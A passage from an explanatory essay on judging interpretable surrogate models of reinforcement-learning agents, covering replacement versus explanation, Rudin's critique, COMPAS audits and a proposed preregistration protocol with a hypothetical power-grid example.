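The policies should then be compared by the paths they take, not by their returns. On the chain from the earlier example, "right" looks like an excellent copy if judged by return, although it departs from the teacher at the first step. Comparing paths shows that "left" follows the teacher for eight steps, and shows where it misses the turn.

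When paths are compared, both policies should start from the same states. If the network or the environment is random, two runs of the network will also differ, and the distance between them gives a baseline for judging the surrogate. Small delays can make two similar drivers look different at every moment, as in the car-following study, so it is better to restart the surrogate regularly from states on the network's path and check how well it predicts the next few seconds.

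Using return to judge other kinds of explanation causes a similar problem. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. But an explanation that correctly identified the cause of an agent's mistakes could score badly, because removing that cause might improve performance.

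### Two surrogates in one project

A project can pursue both goals if it builds a separate model for each. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) do this in *Distill-and-Compare* to audit risk scores whose workings are secret. They fit one readable model to the scores and another to the actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both models use the same records, and both add up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. Subtracting one model's contributions from the other's shows where the scores depart from the outcomes. A single model fitted to a blend of scores and outcomes would average out the difference the auditor is looking for.

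Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores they knew something about. One was a simple formula for the chance that a person stopped by the police has a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three features. The readable copy recovered these weights and gave zero weight to all other features. For a Chicago police score, the researchers gave the copy 16 features, only eight of which the police said they used. The copy assigned almost no importance to the other eight.

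They then applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The two models agreed closely on the effect of prior offenses. But the copy of COMPAS rated African Americans as higher risk than the outcomes supported, and 18- and 19-year-olds as lower risk.

These differences do not show how COMPAS reaches its scores. A test by Tan and colleagues suggests that the records, which came from the news organization ProPublica, lack at least one important feature that COMPAS uses. If that feature is correlated with race, the copy could attribute the feature's effect to race. The comparison is still good evidence of a pattern in the scores and a reason to investigate further.

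The same division works for agents. A team should study Garrido-Merchán's unedited programs and run the edited ones, so it should keep both and label them clearly.

### Rudin's case for replacement

Even if both goals are coherent, one may be better. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people should use readable models from the start. These models can be trained directly on the data and don't have to be surrogates, so their fidelity to any black box is irrelevant.

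She argues that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones, or nearly so. This applies mainly to tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past offenses. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

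COMPAS is her main example. It uses more than 130 inputs, and if people make a mistake in 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain at least one. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

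Rudin's other main argument is that explanations of black boxes are unreliable. If an explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people can't know whether to trust it in a given case. It may also rely on different features than the black box does. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

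The point about features is strong, and it also applies to Tan and colleagues' copy of COMPAS. The other two points are weaker. An exact copy can be as hard to read as the original, as the list of 12,802 rules shows, so perfect fidelity doesn't make the original unnecessary. Anyone who can see both outputs for a case can tell whether they agree, so a bank can check each applicant and withhold the explanation when the outputs differ. But the bank can't learn from matching outputs whether the reasons match.

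Rudin proposes a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She concedes that readable models can take more effort to build, and that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. She also allows that some high-stakes tasks might require a black box, although she had not come across such a task.

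### When the black box stays in service

Her rule allows explaining a model when no readable model performs as well. Nobody has a readable replacement for large language models, so researchers who want to understand how these models behave have to study the models themselves.

Many people who need a model explained can't replace it. An outside auditor of COMPAS, for example, can't make a court switch to a three-rule model. Tan and colleagues designed their method for people who can't query the model and have only a set of past scores and outcomes.

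An explanation can also provide evidence for replacing a model. Rudin describes a network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that the problem would have been noticed with a readable model, "or even an explainable model". A surrogate can reveal such a fault only if it copies the fault. A surrogate trained to diagnose as accurately as possible would probably ignore the word, and the hospital would have no reason to suspect the network.

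## How to fix the objective before the work starts

A hospital that wants a surrogate to reveal faults like this one has to ask for a faithful copy before fitting begins. Bewley tells researchers to decide which of the two problems to solve and then "remain committed to their answers". He doesn't say what the commitment should include, but the mistakes in published studies suggest a short list.

### Seven things to write down

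The whole protocol fits on one page:

1. The use. Either the surrogate will run in place of the black box, or people will study it while the black box stays in service. A team that leaves this open can call almost any result a success. If the tree beats its network, it is a better controller, and if it doesn't, it can still pass as an explanation.
2. The model that the conclusions will be about. This stops a team from testing the tree and then making claims about the network. For an agent, the entry should also say whether the network samples its actions or takes the most probable one.
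3. The primary measure, which alone decides whether the project succeeded. A team that calculates six measures and chooses afterwards will probably find one that looks good. There are plenty to choose from: *Unifying VXAI* sorts measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and finds no consensus on which to use.
4. The inputs or states that the measure covers. Agreement averaged over ordinary days can look excellent even if the surrogate is wrong in every emergency.
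5. The baseline. Agreement of 90% is unimpressive if a surrogate that always gives the network's most common answer scores 88%. For a replacement, the obvious baseline is the network itself, choosing its actions as it does in service.
6. The result that would count as failure, preferably as a number. Nobody can refute a claim that a tree "broadly captures" a network's behavior. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of the inner workings of small language models, argues that researchers who miss a numerical bar they set in advance can't quietly retreat to a weaker claim.
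7. The meaning of each secondary measure. Other measures are worth reporting, but people tend to read them favorably once they know the values. If a tree's high return won't count as evidence that it explains the network, the team should write that down first.

### Two protocols for one power grid

Imagine a grid operator whose neural network chooses a switching action every five minutes to keep power lines from overloading. The setting resembles the real study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, but all the numbers here are made up. A team plans to fit trees with at most 40 leaves and test them on 200 simulated weeks that it has not used for fitting or choosing the trees. This is the protocol for each use:

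| | Replacement | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The tree will control the grid | The network stays in control, and engineers read the tree to learn why the grid sometimes fails |
| Model the claims are about | The tree | The network, taking its most probable action, as it does in service |
| Primary measure | Share of weeks in which the grid stays up | Share of steps at which the tree picks the network's action |
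| States | Those the tree reaches when in control | The last hour before each of the network's failures |
| Baseline | The network, on the same 200 weeks | Always picking the network's most common action |
| Failure | The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the network includes a loss of more than 2 percentage points | Agreement below 80%, or less than 20 points above the baseline |
| Meaning of agreement over all steps | If it is low, staff will need more retraining | It describes routine operation only |
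| Meaning of the tree's performance in control | This is the primary measure | A difference from the network in either direction means the copy is imperfect, and a match proves nothing |

The 2 points are the largest loss the operator would accept in exchange for a controller that its staff can read.

The network keeps the grid up in 150 of the 200 weeks. The team tests two trees:

| | Tree A | Tree B |
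|---|---|---|
| Weeks the grid stays up | 168 | 149 |
| Difference from the network, in percentage points (95% interval) | +3.1 to +14.9 | −3.1 to +2.1 |
| Agreement over all the network's steps | 91% | 89% |
| Agreement in the hour before failures (baseline 35%) | 42% | 90% |
| Verdict as a replacement | Pass | Fail |
| Verdict as an explanation | Fail | Pass |

Tree A keeps the grid up in 28 of the 50 weeks when the network lets it fail, but lets the grid fail in 10 weeks when the network keeps it up. Those 28 weeks are the reason to put tree A in control, but engineers who studied tree A to understand the network's failures would miss more than half of them.

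Tree B does better than the network in three weeks and worse in four, so it keeps the grid up in only one week fewer. A standard test would find no significant difference, but tree B still fails as a replacement, because 200 weeks are too few to rule out a loss of 3 points. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) makes the point that a null result is an absence of evidence, not evidence of no effect.

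Average agreement over all steps would have favored the wrong tree for explanation, because the hours before failures make up less than 0.2% of the network's steps and hardly affect the average.

The explanation protocol tests only whether the tree matches the network's outputs. Engineers who want to know whether the network reacts to line loads or the way equipment is connected need another primary measure. They could change the load on one line in the simulator and count how often the tree predicts the network's new action. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a similar problem in machine translation, where a model might handle gender by relying on a person's profession or by using gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, and only testing their different predictions under unfamiliar conditions can show which one to act on.

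### Projects that commit to readable agents

Vos and Verwer say they want decision trees to replace neural networks, so they limit each tree to 16 leaves and measure its return over 1,000 episodes. Their method, DTPO, has no teacher, so its trees have no model to be faithful to. They compare DTPO with VIPER and two kinds of neural network.

Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, did worse than VIPER in many of the 17 tasks. In the largest of three mazes with holes in the floor, DTPO's trees scored 0.15 on average and VIPER's scored 0.62. In a three-dimensional navigation task, DTPO scored 49.3 and VIPER scored zero because VIPER's teacher failed to learn. The teacher also failed to learn in the chase game. Vos and Verwer conclude that VIPER often does better when its teacher is good.

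*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that also trains trees on reward without a teacher, and evaluates it by return and tree size. On a lunar landing task, SYMPOL's trees had an average return of −57. Trees copied from a network averaged −150 or −197, depending on their depth, while the network itself averaged 241. SYMPOL therefore did better than the other readable trees but much worse than the network, which is the baseline someone should use if they need a controller for the lander.

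The "information loss" in the title is the drop in reward between the model researchers train and the one they apply. Marton and colleagues report a loss of about 3.4 standard deviations for the shallower copied trees and close to zero for SYMPOL, because with SYMPOL they apply the same tree they train.

Reading a SYMPOL tree also uncovered a fault. In a small grid world with lava, the agent reached the goal every time, but its tree contained nothing about the goal. It had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with both in random positions, and it learned to look for the goal. Because the tree was the agent itself, the researchers could diagnose the fault without a fidelity score.

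In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied existing teacher networks into roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. They judged the copies by return and readability instead of agreement with the teachers, which suits a project whose goal is readable agents. This fits Bewley's view that people who build white box agents should be "passionately disinterested" in fidelity for its own sake.

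Kohler and colleagues show that a team also has to choose its measure of readability in advance. They estimate human effort in two ways, by the time a computer needs to choose one action and by the size of the whole policy in bytes. Trees look more readable than neural networks by the first measure, but a neural network can look more readable by the second. They also had to rewrite every policy as plain code with each operation spelled out, because otherwise policies of the same type got nearly the same scores even when their sizes were very different.

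### Projects that commit to studying black boxes

In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) fit a tree to recordings of an agent and never put the tree in control. Each leaf predicts the agent's action, the agent's expected future reward, and how the state will change at the next step. They score the tree by its errors on these three predictions.

The three goals compete for a limited number of leaves, so the user has to weight them. On a simple driving task, Bewley and Lawry found weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to be a good compromise, but they say the best choice depends on the intended application. A team that wants to explain an agent's actions should therefore set the weights before seeing which ones produce the most attractive picture.

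They also studied the highest-scoring lunar lander in a public collection of trained agents, and chose a tree with 450 leaves based on its validation error. The tree indicated that the agent did better when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. The evidence consists of plots and simulated paths made from the tree, so a good next step would be to start the agent itself from mirror-image positions. A protocol could specify in advance how small a difference in return would refute the claim.

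The first half of Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (2024), continues this work by using trees to describe how agents behave and how they change during training. In the second half, he learns trees from human feedback and uses them as reward functions for training new agents. These trees should therefore be judged by how well agents learn from them. Bewley tested them on four benchmark tasks and an aircraft-handling problem. The two halves use trees for different purposes and test them differently, though the thesis as a whole is not committed to explanation.

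### Preregistration

A protocol is useless if the team fills it in after seeing the results. A team that tried to replace the network and failed could report Tree B's 90% agreement before failures as if that had been its goal. Kerr called this HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known, in a 1998 psychology paper. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before they collect or analyze their data.

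*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts preregistration to machine learning. It illustrates the need with an example about predicting how widely social media posts spread. If researchers ask whether a post will get at least 10 reposts, the model's accuracy is close to 100%, mostly because few posts do. If they ask how many reposts it will get, the model accounts for only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

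Hofman and colleagues' form has two parts. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the measures and the baselines. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record how they trained it, whether they have already looked at the test data, and any changes to the first part. For a surrogate, all seven items above belong in the first part. Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving dated versions of the form in the project's code repository could be enough.

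Six doctoral students tried the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a plan before training. One registered a way of filling in missing answers and later decided that another was better, but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data, even though they had just used a form meant to prevent this.

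### Does it change results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US agency. Before 2000, when researchers did not register these trials in advance, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers registered every trial, only 2 of 25 did.

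Twelve of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, almost half of the trials could have reported a success. This is a strong reason to decide in advance what secondary measures will mean. But the drop comes from comparing two periods, and other things may have changed around 2000, so registration may not account for all of it.

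The evidence on preregistration from psychology is mixed. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019) found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered studies, measured as a correlation, compared with 0.36 in studies that were not preregistered. But in *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered and found almost no difference in the share of positive results (69% and 68%). The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

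This may be because many registries accept plans without checking them. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) examined a registry for research on psychic abilities whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to nearly all of them, and don't allow changes once testing begins. Researchers found support for 16% of their hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same journals. Wiseman and Watt call the result indicative rather than definitive, because researchers chose whether to register.

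None of this evidence concerns interpretability. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), publication venues for AI research did not require preregistration at the time. Some interpretability researchers now preregister their work anyway. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on how language models lose rules learned earlier in training, lists every registered prediction and whether it passed. The researchers had named results that would refute their claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred. For *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on scoring descriptions of individual neurons, the researchers wrote out three possible outcomes before they extended a pilot from 40 neurons to 400. They also list the analyses they did not register.

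These studies show that preregistration is practical in interpretability, but not that it changes the conclusions. The main argument for it is still that it could have exposed mistakes, such as judging an explanation by how well the surrogate performs. That seems to be enough reason to preregister, since writing one page takes little effort.

### Room for exploration

Someone who has just started to examine a network may not know what to ask. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) accepts that exploration needs a good deal of freedom, but warns that people become overconfident when researchers present an exploratory finding as confirmed. In the trial by Hofman and colleagues, one student worried that an earlier project, which had led to useful insights about neural networks, could not have been preregistered. The student then realized that the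 project had been exploratory and that preregistration was not meant for it.

A team doing exploratory work should still decide whether it is looking for a better controller or trying to understand an existing one, since this determines which patterns are interesting. It can leave the rest of the form blank and label its findings as exploratory. When a pattern looks promising, the team completes the form and tests the pattern on new data.

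Researchers should also report how many alternatives they tried. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes questions about how many versions of a prompt the researchers explored and which models they tested. For surrogates, the equivalent would be the number of trees, sizes and measures tried.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises a different worry, that researchers may become more attached to their ideas and defend a plan because they have gone on record with it. This is a real risk if they write on the form only that they hope the tree will be faithful. It is less serious if they also write down what would count as failure, because they have then gone on record with that too.

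### Dated amendments and fresh data

Aims also change for good reasons. Suppose the grid team wrote in its protocol that the network in service takes the most probable action, then learns halfway through that it samples its actions. If the team kept to the plan, it would be explaining a policy that is not in use. The team should leave the original entry in place and add a dated amendment, recording what it is changing, why, and which results it has already seen.

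The date of a plan matters because people may change the plan to suit the results. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) found that trials whose registered main outcome had changed were more likely to report a significant result. A change made before any data exist is much less worrying. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of features in the language model Gemma, the researchers revised their design once to correct an error, recorded the revision, and froze the plan again before they saw any experimental data.

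Disclosure helps even without a registered plan. Vos and Verwer report that they made their navigation task easier because no learning method had found a good policy in the original. They cut the agent's chance of disappearing at each step to a fifth. The change was sensible, but readers need to know about it because the task is one of DTPO's clearest wins over VIPER. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their plan by excluding some hypotheses. They reported the result with and without those hypotheses, and it hardly differed.

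The team needs fresh evaluation data if it has already seen results that bear on the amendment, or if it has used the test weeks to choose among trees. Suppose 20 trees would each keep the grid running in 75% of weeks in the long run, and the team tests each one on a separate set of 100 weeks. By luck alone, the best tree will score about 83% on average. Kohler and colleagues guard against this by running the best policy of each type again on 100 new episodes.

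New episodes are easy to produce for simulated agents, so the grid team can generate another 200 weeks after it amends the protocol. For the explanation, it also has to run the network again to get a new set of failures. It should fix the number of weeks in advance. If it kept adding weeks until tree B's interval cleared the 2-point limit, the interval's stated confidence level would no longer hold.

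Researchers who study language models can register a test before the model it will use is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered a protocol and the rules for which future models would qualify. The main test used the first qualifying model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the protocol to it. A team that has explained one version of a network could test its explanation on the next version in the same way, but only if it claims that the explanation holds for both.

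### When the measure itself is bad

Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers can also register a measure that is a poor proxy for real-world success. In the grid example, a tree could keep the grid up in more weeks by cutting off a small town whenever the lines were heavily loaded. That tree would pass the replacement protocol even though no operator should install it.

The team should then report that the tree passed, explain why the measure was inadequate, and refuse to deploy the tree. It can add a limit on disconnected customers in an amendment and test the next tree on data from new weeks. If the team quietly replaced the measure, other teams could repeat the mistake.

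A grid operator who read the draft protocol before the work started would probably ask about disconnected customers at once, and so catch the problem. If the goal is an explanation, the best reader is an engineer who has to act on the result, because they know which of the network's decisions need explaining.
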